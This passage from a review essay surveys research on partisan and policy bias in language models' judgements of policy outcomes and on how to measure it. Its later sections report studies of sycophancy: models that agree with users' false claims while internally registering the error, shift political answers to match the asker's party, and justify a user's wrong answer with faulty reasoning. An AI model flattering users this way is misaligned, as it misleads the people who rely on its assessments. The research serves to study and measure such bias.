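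Yeste and colleagues cite a much larger audit with a similar result. Elbouanani and colleagues varied only the named person or organisation across 1.9 billion data points, and found that models penalised right-wing politicians and favoured left-wing ones. Neither result shows how models judge a policy's outcome. A model might vote against a far-right party's motion because it predicts that the party would carry it out harshly, not because of how it would judge the results.

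Credit also depends on what a model assumes about the people in charge, such as how competent they are. In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured associations of this kind for parties and leaders in the United States and India. They asked six models which of two nearly identical sentences was more plausible, changing only the party or leader named. The sentences covered themes such as honesty, competence and leadership, and some accused politicians of serious crimes.

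In the American pairs, the models linked Democrats to something positive 600 times and Republicans 48 times. They linked Republicans to something negative 580 times and Democrats 43 times. In the Indian pairs, by contrast, the governing BJP received both the most positive and the most negative associations, and the models treated the current prime minister, Narendra Modi, about evenly.

We can infer little about the strength of the association from the American ratios (about 13 to 1 in both cases). As with yes-or-no answers at temperature zero, a model that finds a sentence only slightly more plausible with "Democrats" in it can choose that version every time. The ratios also don't directly measure how models assign credit for a policy's results, because the sentences contain no policy and no result. At most, they show that the models had party associations they could use if a question about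 a hiring credit left the governor's competence open. Nobody has tested whether models use the associations that way.

### When the name doesn't fit the position

Models may also react to a name because it doesn't seem to fit the text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) studied this using nationalities instead of parties. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country, or an AI model.

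When no author was named, average agreement was above 90%, whichever model wrote the statement and whichever rated it. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement most for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on politics and international relations. On those topics, agreement fell by 14 points for Grok and 3 for o3-mini, while Mistral's drop was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

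DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China Principle, which treats Taiwan as part of China. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* interprets the drop as a reaction to the mismatch between the author and the position, though it cautions that a model's written reasons don't prove how it arrived at a rating. Distrust of Chinese people seems a less likely explanation, because on the war in Gaza DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements under a Chinese name and slightly less with those under an American one.

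A mismatch between party and policy could produce what looks like partisan asymmetry. Suppose a question describes a Republican governor who greatly expanded welfare payments, after which poverty fell. A model might give a low score because the story seems unlikely, and a higher one if the governor is a Democrat because the story is more familiar. This is less likely with a policy that either party might enact, such as a hiring credit. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of the study, recommends asking each question with and without the source. This would show the effect of naming the source, but not whether prejudice or a mismatch caused it.

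Yeste and colleagues found some evidence of the same problem in an experiment with Spanish leaders' names. Adding the real author's name to a post lowered support for it by 0.07 to 0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1. Adding an implausible name, such as an opposition leader's on a post that speaks for the government, lowered support by 0.15 to 0.23. These were different posts, so the comparison isn't exact.

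Their posts about the economy and employment are the closest to the hiring credit. On these posts, the name of the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, lowered support by at most 0.03, compared with about 0.05 for the centre-right leader Alberto Núñez Feijóo and 0.18 to 0.19 for the radical-right leader Santiago Abascal. The effects were much larger on corruption, where every leader's name lowered support by 0.17 to 0.40. An average over all topics would therefore be a poor guide to how names affect judgements about the economy. But the economic posts are still politicians' own messages, so a persona that rejects one may be objecting to the boast rather than the policy.

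### The skin-cream problem

A question about policy results can have a correct answer if it includes a comparison group. Research on *motivated numeracy* uses a table with such a group to study whether people do arithmetic differently when the answer has political implications. One version of the table reports a trial of a skin cream for rashes, and the other reports what happened to crime in cities that did or didn't ban carrying concealed handguns. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the same pattern as the originals.

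| Skin-cream version | Gun-control version | Rash got better / crime fell | Rash got worse / crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | Banned concealed handguns | 210 | 90 |
| Did not use it | Did not ban them | 80 | 20 |

Of the 300 people who used the cream, 210 (70%) got better, compared with 80 of the 100 (80%) who didn't use it, so people who used the cream did worse. At a glance the cream seems to work, because 210 is by far the largest number. In the other version, the same numbers mean that cities with a ban did worse. Swapping the two column headings reverses the correct answer without changing the arithmetic.

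Dan Kahan and colleagues gave problems like these to about 1,100 Americans in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics. On gun control, people were more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, and this difference was greatest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan thinks this happens because people who dislike the obvious answer look for a reason to reject it, and those who are good with numbers can find one.

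The second part of this finding has not held up well. In 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues published a large replication with an analysis plan fixed in advance. People again favoured answers that fitted their politics, but there was no good evidence that this bias increased steadily with numerical ability. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand also found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. The evidence that people read a table more accurately when they like its result is therefore stronger than the evidence that more numerate people are more biased.

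This task leaves less room for a justified difference than most questions about policy. Having good reason to think that handgun bans reduce crime doesn't change which row of the table has the higher percentage. Prior beliefs could still affect who checks their arithmetic, because a person who finds the obvious answer surprising may take a second look for reasons unrelated to party loyalty.

### Models with and without a political persona

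In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to evaluate evidence on gun control. They assigned the models eight personas covering four political and social characteristics. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to evaluate the evidence correctly when the correct answer suited the persona. This was the largest effect, not a typical one, and it is a relative increase. For example, a model that was right 40% of the time when the correct answer conflicted with its persona would be right 76% of the time when the answer suited it.

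In a second task, personas made models up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Prompts designed to remove the bias mostly failed, as did the instruction to ignore the party in Vallejo Vera and Driggers's experiment.

Of all these studies, this one comes closest to the hiring credit in its evidence, because the model sees a policy and what happened after it. But the party belongs to the judge. Dash and colleagues changed who was supposedly reading the table, whereas a label swap changes who supposedly passed the law. (A user who mentions their own party can also change a model's answers, as *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found, which is a different matter again.)

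Pate, He and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. They gave ten models, without any persona, the materials from four earlier studies of people. Those studies had 8,558 participants in total and asked about subjects such as an energy law, fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts. The studies varied what people learned about the parties' positions and whether the instructions encouraged loyalty or accuracy. In one study, people followed their party more closely after learning that they would have to justify their party affiliation.

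If models reasoned as people do, the conditions that raised people's support for a policy should also have raised the models' support. Pate and colleagues tested this with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares the order of the conditions by support among people with their order by support among models. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and the researchers judged none to be strong. Only three of the 22 correlations they could calculate were both positive and statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The models' ratings of argument strength also matched people's ratings poorly.

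The two results can both be true. Dash and colleagues gave the model a partisan persona, so some answers suited its assigned side and others did not. A model without a persona has no party affiliation to justify, so telling it to justify one may have no effect. Where the original studies reported results by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats, reasoning that most models lean left. But a model can prefer left-wing policies without following Democratic leaders the way a loyal Democrat does.

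Dash and colleagues counted correct readings of a table, while Pate and colleagues mostly measured support for policies, which has no correct answer. A low correlation with people also doesn't mean that party labels had no effect, because a model could react strongly to party names in a pattern that people don't share. The Austrian experiment found clear effects of party names on models without personas. Pate and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that models don't imitate people's motivated reasoning by default, but not that they would treat two governors equally.

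It is also doubtful that the personas in Dash and colleagues' study reasoned as partisans do, since a model may have learned how partisans are supposed to react to evidence on gun control and acted accordingly. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compared personas with the 526 American voters they were based on, who had attended an event with balanced briefings on policy. After the event, the voters' hostility to the other party had fallen by 0.21 points on a 0-to-10 scale. When the personas read the briefings, GPT-5.1's became 0.50 points more hostile, those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed.

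Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as gardening, chess and the history of pasta. Hostility among the GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas fell by 0.75 points, more than three times the drop among the voters after the real briefings. The arguments in the briefings can't have caused this drop. So a persona can convincingly resemble a partisan on one task but respond to information quite differently from a person on another.

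### What refusals hide

Models often didn't answer Pate and colleagues' questions. The researchers excluded a model from a comparison if more than 10% of its expected answers were missing in any condition, which removed 18 of the 40 possible comparisons between a model and a human study. Claude 4.5 Haiku was excluded from all four studies and Gemini 2.5 Flash from three. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and the small Qwen2.5-7B were included in all four, and these are old models by late-2026 standards. The finding that models show no human-like pattern therefore applies mainly to the models that answered often enough to be included.

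Missing answers would matter less if they were random, but Pate and colleagues found signs that the information in a prompt affected whether a model gave an opinion. A model can therefore refuse because of the party label the researcher is testing. Suppose a model scores the Democrat's hiring credit 4 out of 5 in all 100 runs. If it always answered, it would score the Republican's credit 4 in 60 runs and 2 in the other 40, averaging 3.2, so the true asymmetry is 0.8 points. If it declines to answer in those 40 runs, the remaining scores average 4 and the asymmetry disappears. If it declines in the 60 favourable runs instead, the average falls to 2 and the asymmetry appears to be 2 points.

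If researchers count refusals as bias, a single score mixes whether a model answers with how it answers. *Poli-Bias* (2026) had this problem when it swapped the countries in descriptions of international conflicts. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise of the question for one country but not the other in 22.3% of the main pairs, and Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14.2%. No other model did so in more than 2.8%. These two models had the largest gaps between the main pairs and the control pairs, but their bias scores fell substantially once *Poli-Bias* excluded pairs with refusals or rejected premises. Much of their apparent bias was in whether they accepted the question. The same problem would arise if a model assessed one governor's hiring credit but declined to assess the other's.

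## Leaning towards a policy and leaning towards a party

A model can judge one party's policies more favourably even when its judgement doesn't depend on which party enacts them. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok all forecast better outcomes for 2025 under Kamala Harris than under Donald Trump. Harris and Trump differed in both party and policy, so the models may have leaned towards her party or towards her policies. If they leaned only towards her policies, they would have made the same forecasts for a Republican who shared them.

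A *policy lean* is a tendency to favour one kind of policy, such as market or government solutions, whoever enacts it. It can't affect the result of a label swap on the hiring credit, because the policy is the same under both governors. It becomes a problem when a test gives each party only its usual policies, which is tempting because it makes the questions sound realistic.

### Crossing policies with parties

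Suppose a researcher tells a model about a Democratic governor who raised the minimum wage and a Republican governor who cut business taxes, and says that unemployment then fell from 6.1% to 4.9% in both states. The model scores the Democrat's policy 4.0 out of 5 and the Republican's 3.2. To find out why, the researcher must also ask about a Republican who raised the minimum wage and a Democrat who cut business taxes. This *crossed design* pairs each policy with each party. The invented scores below show four models that this design can tell apart.

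| What drives the model's scores | Wage rise, Democrat | Wage rise, Republican | Tax cut, Democrat | Tax cut, Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy lean only | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Partisan asymmetry only | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Dislike of unusual pairings | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

The first two models give identical scores to the usual pairings (the first and last columns of scores), so a test with only those pairings can't distinguish them. With all four scores, the researcher can get the partisan asymmetry as in a label swap, by subtracting the Republicans' average from the Democrats'. Comparing the policies in the same way gives the policy lean:

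policy lean = average score for the wage rise − average score for the tax cut

The gap between the two usual pairings equals the sum of the lean and the asymmetry, so it can also hide a bias when the two cancel out. The third model leans towards tax cuts by 0.8 points and towards Democrats by 0.8 points, so the usual pairings show no gap.

The fourth model has neither a lean nor an asymmetry on average, but it marks down any governor who does something unexpected for their party. *Polistemics* gives some evidence on how models handle such surprises. In one condition, it replaced a party's position with that of the party ideologically farthest from it. The models' overall scores for reporting the position stayed within a point of the 97% they reached on the real positions. But they toned down the party's language more often, which lowered their scores for preserving it by about 13 points on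 average. Surprise probably has more room to affect a judgment of whether a policy worked than a report of a party's position. Policies that either party could plausibly enact, such as the hiring credit, avoid most of this problem.

### Predicting what a policy does

In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) looked for a policy lean using cause-and-effect questions with published answers. They started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each has a cause, an outcome, the direction of the effect and a paragraph about the setting. The model gets everything except the direction and predicts whether the cause raised the outcome, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects.

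People with different economic views would expect different answers to some of these questions. For example, someone who trusts markets may expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while someone who favours government intervention may expect employment not to fall. To find such cases, Lee and colleagues asked four models which direction each side would expect. The models were given the paper's title but not its published result, though they might have memorised the result. The researchers took a majority vote on each side's expectation and called a case contested if the two expectations differed. This gave 1,056 contested cases, about a tenth of the total. Two economics professors checked the classification of 126 cases, one accepting 94% and the other 98%.

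The published result matched the pro-government side's expectation in 507 of the contested cases and the pro-market side's in 371. Of the 20 models tested, 17 were more accurate when the pro-government side was right. The closed models averaged 72.5% accuracy on those cases and 64.1% on the pro-market ones, while the open-weight models averaged 66.1% and 51.9%. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which did slightly better on the pro-market cases. All three were among the newer models in the test, but GPT-5.2 was also fairly new and did 10 points better on the pro-government cases.

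The gap varied by subject, from 20 points in health care and 15 in welfare to 1 in trade. Harder questions on the pro-market side don't seem to explain the gap. When Lee and colleagues matched cases by subject and difficulty, the average gap across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 points to 9.5. The matching relied on difficulty ratings from GPT-5-mini, which has a pro-government gap of its own. Rewording the prompt also made little difference.

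Part of the lean seems to come from pretraining. Two Qwen models already had gaps of 10 and 11.5 points before developers trained them to follow instructions, and gaps of 20 and 16 points afterward.

### What the published record could do to the gap

A model could produce a gap like this without favouring government intervention, just by learning which answers are more common. Of the 878 published results, 57.7% were on the pro-government side. Of the models' predictions that matched either side, 59.5% matched the pro-government side.

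Suppose a model knows the answer in half of the cases and guesses in the rest, picking the pro-government answer 57.7% of the time because that is how often it is right. It will get 79% of the pro-government cases right and 71% of the pro-market ones, a gap of nearly 8 points, which is close to the average for the closed models. A model that knew fewer answers would guess more often and have a larger gap, as the open-weight models did.

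The direction of the errors helps to separate this kind of guessing from a stronger lean. The guessing model above would make about 107 errors in each direction, pro-government and pro-market. The closed models made only 2.3 more pro-government errors than pro-market errors per 100 errors, on average. For the open-weight models, the excess was 7.3. Guessing from the published record could therefore explain much of the closed models' gap, but it fits the open-weight models less well.

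Such guesses are reasonable if the journals accurately reflect how policies turn out. Lee and colleagues note that the journals may not, because researchers choose which questions to study and journals choose which results to publish. Economists' politics could also affect the published results. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, trained software on articles by economists whose campaign donations or petition signatures revealed their politics, then used it to predict other economists' politics from their writing. Economists with more left-wing predicted politics tended to publish estimates that supported more government intervention.

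The differences were large enough to matter for policy. For one estimate used to set taxes on top incomes, replacing the most left-wing authors' figure with the most right-wing authors' lowers the best tax rate from 77% to 60%. Jelveh and colleagues couldn't establish that politics caused the difference. They also cite Californian voter records in which registered Democrats outnumber Republicans 2.8 to 1 among economists. If the published record does lean left, some of the "correct" answers in the test by Lee and colleagues may be too favourable to government, and a model that had learned them would score well by repeating the error.

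Lee and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that models prefer to answer "raised" and pro-government results are more often positive. Controlling for the direction of the published effect shrank the pro-government advantage by only about a tenth, and the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.5 times as high in pro-government cases. This doesn't rule out selective publication, because that would require knowing the unpublished results.

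### Which outcomes count as success

A model can also have a policy lean because of what it values, even if it predicts the effects of every policy correctly. *Left Leaning Models* measured this with a *conjoint experiment*, which varies several features of a choice at once to measure how much each one matters. The paper asked models to act as a minister or central banker and rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend a policy, such as a fiscal stimulus or a tax reform. Each policy came with forecasts for seven outcomes, each with two possible values. Five policies with 128 combinations of forecasts made 640 descriptions, and GPT-4o mini rated each one 100 times. The table shows how much each forecast changed the model's rating on average.

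| Forecast | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Higher inequality | −14.3 |
| Greater risk to financial stability | −12.7 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 |
| Higher growth | +2.9 |

By these weights, a policy that lowers unemployment but raises public debt gains about 7 points, while one that raises growth but also inequality loses about 11. If Democrats in a test usually enact the first kind of policy and Republicans the second, the model will appear to favour Democrats even if it ignores party labels. A judge that gave most weight to growth and debt could reach the opposite verdicts from the same forecasts.

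The models gave growth little weight partly because of the forecasts the experiment used. Even "low" growth was half a percentage point above the baseline, and "high" growth was two points above it, so both were good news, whereas the debt forecasts went from below 60% of GDP to 90%. A recession might have lowered the ratings much more. The December 2025 revision of *Left Leaning Models* added tests with different numbers, in which ratings responded sensibly to the size of a change but also showed loss aversion, with a loss affecting them more than an equal gain.

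Four other models rated the fiscal stimulus, and unemployment again mattered most. Higher unemployment lowered ratings by 36 points for GPT-4o and 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which suggests some models judge a policy largely by what happens to jobs. But these models date from 2024 and early 2025.

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on a related choice. Each model assigned tasks to workers and could aim for higher company revenue or more equal pay. Equalising pay cost roughly 30% of the highest possible revenue. On a scale from 0 (equality) to 1 (efficiency), Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69 and the other 15 models scored below 0.35, with Claude 4.5 Opus at 0.01. Almost all the models could maximise either goal when told to, so most of these scores probably reflect a choice between the goals rather than a lack of skill.

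Fish and colleagues also compared their scores with a survey in which Americans rated the political slant of models' answers. The companies whose models most favoured equality also had the models that respondents rated as most slanted towards Democrats. This comparison covers only four companies, but it suggests that people may see a model's preference for certain outcomes as a preference for a party.

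A model's values can affect its verdict less when the question defines success, for example as the number of jobs a hiring credit created.

### Whether surprising findings explain the gap

Models might also do worse on pro-market findings because those findings are more surprising. Many are findings that a well-meant programme had an unwelcome side effect, and a model that judges by what sounds likely would tend to get these wrong.

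*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested how models handle surprising findings, using 40 real policies and practices that researchers had already studied. Most of the questions asked what would have happened to an outcome without the policy, and each finding was classified as obvious, ambiguous or counterintuitive. Four models answered each question ten times with each of five prompts, giving 8,000 answers. In one counterintuitive case, Israeli daycare centres started fining parents for picking up their children late, and lateness increased. The models got this case right only 39% of the time.

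The models were no less accurate overall when a finding was counterintuitive. On questions about the direction of an effect, they were right 69% of the time for counterintuitive findings and 68% for obvious ones. They got nearly 99% of the yes-or-no questions right, but the correct answer to all 14 was "no", so always answering "no" would have earned a perfect score.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised their accuracy by 27 points on obvious findings but only 14 on counterintuitive ones. He suggests that the reasoning starts from the intuitive answer and only partly overcomes it. Taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy on counterintuitive findings only from 69% to 72%, so repeating a question does little to correct errors about what a policy does.

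This probably explains little of the gap that Lee and colleagues found. They told the model that it was an expert economist and asked for its prediction before its reasons. The most similar prompt in He's paper told the model that it was an experienced econometrician, and with that prompt the model did better on counterintuitive findings (65%) than on directional questions as a whole (53%).

Counterintuitive findings aren't always pro-market, either. He's list includes the findings that New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage rise did not reduce employment and that letting people carry concealed handguns increased violent crime. Both are awkward for people who want less regulation. But the list also includes "ban the box" laws, which limit when employers can ask about criminal records and appear to have backfired.

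The evidence from He is too limited to settle the matter, because only eight of the directional questions had counterintuitive answers and the three people who checked the classification agreed only modestly. A better test, which nobody appears to have run, would be to rate the 878 cases from Lee and colleagues by how surprising their findings are, then measure how much of the gap remains between equally surprising ones.

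### Different questions, different leans

Researchers usually measure a model's political lean by giving it a questionnaire. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared this method with asking models to vote on actual laws. He first gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, and compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, based on the government's official summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused to answer in the main version of the test, which left eight models.

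The eight models agreed most with left and centre-left parties on the questionnaire, and least with the right. On the referendums, most of the models were closest to the centre parties. The models were 4 points closer to the left-wing Social Democrats than to the centrist Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how far left it voted, though eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

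Some models may simply favor the status quo. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Since left-wing parties recommended a yes vote more often, a model that rejects most proposals will disagree with them more often. Barmettler also suggests that models agree with progressive principles but become more cautious when a specific law makes the drawbacks concrete. Reading the arguments against a proposal can't be the main reason for this caution, because the questionnaire included arguments for and against while the referendum summaries did not.

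The two tests also differed in format. The questionnaire had four possible answers and the referendums only two, which lowered agreement with every party. Barmettler argues that this can't explain why the models moved closer to the centre than to the left.

Memorisation is a more serious problem, because the referendum results may have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.4's votes matched those of the Swiss majority 98% of the time. Barmettler argues that memorising a result wouldn't determine which party a model's votes match. But if Swiss voters usually side with the centre parties, a model that repeats the results will look centrist. Agreement with voters didn't fall significantly for referendums held after a model's release. This is some evidence against memorisation, but the two models he reports on in detail had only eight such votes each.

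Other studies also find that a model's apparent lean depends on the method. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) asked models for policy recommendations for the United States, and GPT-4o mini labeled most of them left-leaning. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models looked fairly moderate compared with legislators and judges. But compared with ordinary voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and some were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

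A model that endorses a minimum wage on a questionnaire might still rate it unlikely that a particular rise reduced unemployment. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's lean towards a policy with a questionnaire and subtract it from the gap between the model's ratings of two governors. The crossed design avoids this problem because it measures the lean and the partisan asymmetry on the same vignettes and the same scale.

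## What a sincere answer would be for a language model

A crossed design shows how a model's scores change with the policy and the party, but it doesn't test whether those scores are sincere. Survey researchers have learned not to assume that people's answers are sincere. Roy, the imaginary Republican who has seen a healthy economy and reports a poor one, would mislead a researcher who recorded only his answer. A model's scores might be misleading in a similar way if its stated verdict on the hiring credit differed from the estimate it would use for other purposes.

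The argument that models can respond expressively has three premises:

1. A model has a fairly stable estimate of whether a policy worked.
2. It sometimes states a different verdict.
3. The difference between the two depends on the audience.

Training can give a language model a substitute for the motive to cheer for a party, even though the model has no party and may have no private belief to hide. The people who rate its replies during post-training often prefer ones that agree with the user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite evidence that such training can make models agree with users more, and that instruction training has this effect on political questions when the prompt describes the user as liberal or conservative.

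In *accommodation*, a model shifts its answer towards what it infers the asker wants to hear, so its answer depends on the asker's party rather than its own. An accommodating model might praise a Democratic governor's hiring credit to a Democrat and doubt it to a Republican, then do the reverse for a Republican governor's. Averaged over both askers, its answers would show no partisan asymmetry.

### Whether a model has an estimate to misstate

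The point about private beliefs depends on what a belief is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, in which you believe something if you are disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. Other accounts also require an internal structure that represents the thing believed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) doesn't require such a structure, but warns that models' beliefs depend on context far more than people's do. For example, a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

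A researcher can avoid much of this dispute by testing whether a single estimate predicts many of a model's answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per setting, they asked for 16 outputs, including a probability, a yes-or-no decision and whether to accept various bets. They then inferred one number between 0 and 1 from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

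This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, just asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the action as a bet.

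The estimate is not entirely stable, though. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model may therefore form part of its estimate of the hiring credit while writing the reply, much as people form an opinion about unemployment when an interviewer asks. None of the three settings was about politics, and Smolin and Wilder didn't vary who was asking. The results make it reasonable to talk about a capable model's estimate, but they don't show that the estimate stays the same when the asker is partisan.

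### Agreeing with something false

The best evidence that models sometimes state what they don't hold true comes from trivia. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied how twelve open-weight models process a user's false claim, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Pandey looked at attention heads, small components that pass information between parts of the text. Many of the heads that responded most strongly to false statements also responded most strongly when a user held a false belief. In the median model, the two sets overlapped by 67%.

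Disabling the shared heads in one small model, Gemma-2-2B, raised how often it agreed with false beliefs from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy at judging statements on their own hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these models register the user's error and agree anyway, which would be the closest a model could come to misreporting. But the accuracy check is less informative for some of the other models. Qwen3-8B scored 50% before and after, which is what guessing would score if half the statements were true.

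Training can reduce the agreement without removing the mechanism behind it. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with false beliefs 39% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base but newer post-training, agreed 3.5% of the time. Llama 3.3 still had most of the shared heads. Pandey suggests that the old behaviour might return under prompts that get around the newer training.

Agreement with opinions seems to work differently from agreement with false statements. When Pandey used contested claims with no factual answer, many of the same heads were involved, but the pattern they produced was almost unrelated to the one for false statements. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that the two kinds of agreement had more similar representations in Gemma-3-12B than in Llama-3.1-8B. A conversation about the hiring credit could involve both kinds. If a user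 insists that unemployment rose when the figures show that it fell, agreeing is like agreeing with the false claim about Sydney. If the user insists that the governor deserves no credit, there may be no error for the model to register.

Models that reason in writing before they answer can also do something like congenial inference. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that reasoning usually made models less likely to give in to the user, but that they sometimes justified the user's answer with calculation errors, faulty logic or one-sided arguments. In the three open models whose internals they examined, the tendency to agree changed during the reasoning, so the prompt alone didn't determine it. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) partly predicted how far a model leaned towards a user's wrong answer from its internal state at the end of each sentence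 of reasoning. The predictions explained from 48% of the variation for the smallest model to 74% in the best case.

Suppose a Republican asks whether a Democratic governor's hiring credit worked. The model might write that unemployment was falling across the country, never mention that the credit was refundable, and then conclude that the credit failed. Like Roy when he forgets about his sister's new job, the model would not be hiding a different verdict.

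An unsure model could also have a good reason to move towards the user's view, so *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) studies conformity in relation to how uncertain a model is. If a user runs a business in the state and says that the credit led them to hire people, that is evidence about whether the credit worked. The user's party is much weaker evidence. If a model shifts its verdict just as far for a party label as for relevant experience, it is hard to argue that the verdict is its sincere best guess.

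### How answers change with the asker

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel tested whether models' political answers depend on the audience. In April 2026 they gave three questionnaires to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, and collected 30,990 responses. The questionnaires were the Political Compass Test, Pew's Political Typology quiz, and a set of 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys, for which they had Democrats' and Republicans' own answers.

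When the prompt didn't describe the asker, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of the Pew survey questions. Törnberg and Schimmel then added a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" to the 500 questions that divided the parties most. In a follow-up with the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked each model to predict which answer the asker wanted to hear.

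| Asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across models) | How often the model thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Not described | 70–77% | 75% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure was the distance between the models' answers and each party's. It shifted eight times as much for a conservative asker as for a progressive one. They think this is because the models already assume a left-leaning audience. When asked who was probably asking, the models described a researcher, pollster or similar person 94% of the time, usually citing the multiple-choice format. If they are right, standard tests of political bias partly measure how a model adapts its answers to the researcher it assumes is asking. They still treat the left lean as real, since the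 models did give those answers.

Some of the asymmetry may come from where the models started. A model that is closer to Democrats on 75% of questions can move at most 25 points to the left but 75 points to the right. If it moves to 90% for a progressive and 30% for a conservative, the second shift is three times as large (45 points versus 15), but each covers 60% of the available distance.

The added sentence might also work as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation because the models that leaned furthest left moved the most to the right (a correlation of 0.80). They would expect a model with firm left-wing views to resist. But if all six models had read the sentence as that instruction, they would have ended up with similar answers, and those that started furthest left would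 have moved the most. The correlation therefore doesn't rule out instruction-following, and it is imprecise because it comes from only six models.

The models' guesses about the asker are also hard to interpret. They rated the undescribed asker's politics at 3.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). That is almost exactly the midpoint, yet they predicted that this person would want the Democratic answer 75% of the time. They may have named the answer they were about to give, or the one that seemed correct. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that such reports may not match how a model produces its answers.

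Whichever explanation is right, such large shifts are hard to reconcile with a fixed political position. They are much weaker evidence about how models judge policy outcomes, because the questionnaires mostly ask for attitudes and don't describe a governor's policy and what happened after it. A model could be more critical of the minimum wage when talking to a Republican and still give everyone the same estimate of its effect on jobs. The experiment also changed the asker's party rather than the governor's. It does give a reason to doubt that swapping the governor's party label is neutral when the prompt doesn't describe the asker, because the model may already be answering as if a particular kind of person had asked.

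### Askers with opinions, histories and memories

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the hiring credit case by giving models the results of policies. They wrote 450 short news items with evidence for both sides. One reported that after a government tightened air quality standards, new renewable energy investment projects rose by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. Thirteen models commented on each item, and three graders scored the comments from −10 (left-leaning) to +10 (right-leaning). The researchers varied the description of the user and kept the news the same.

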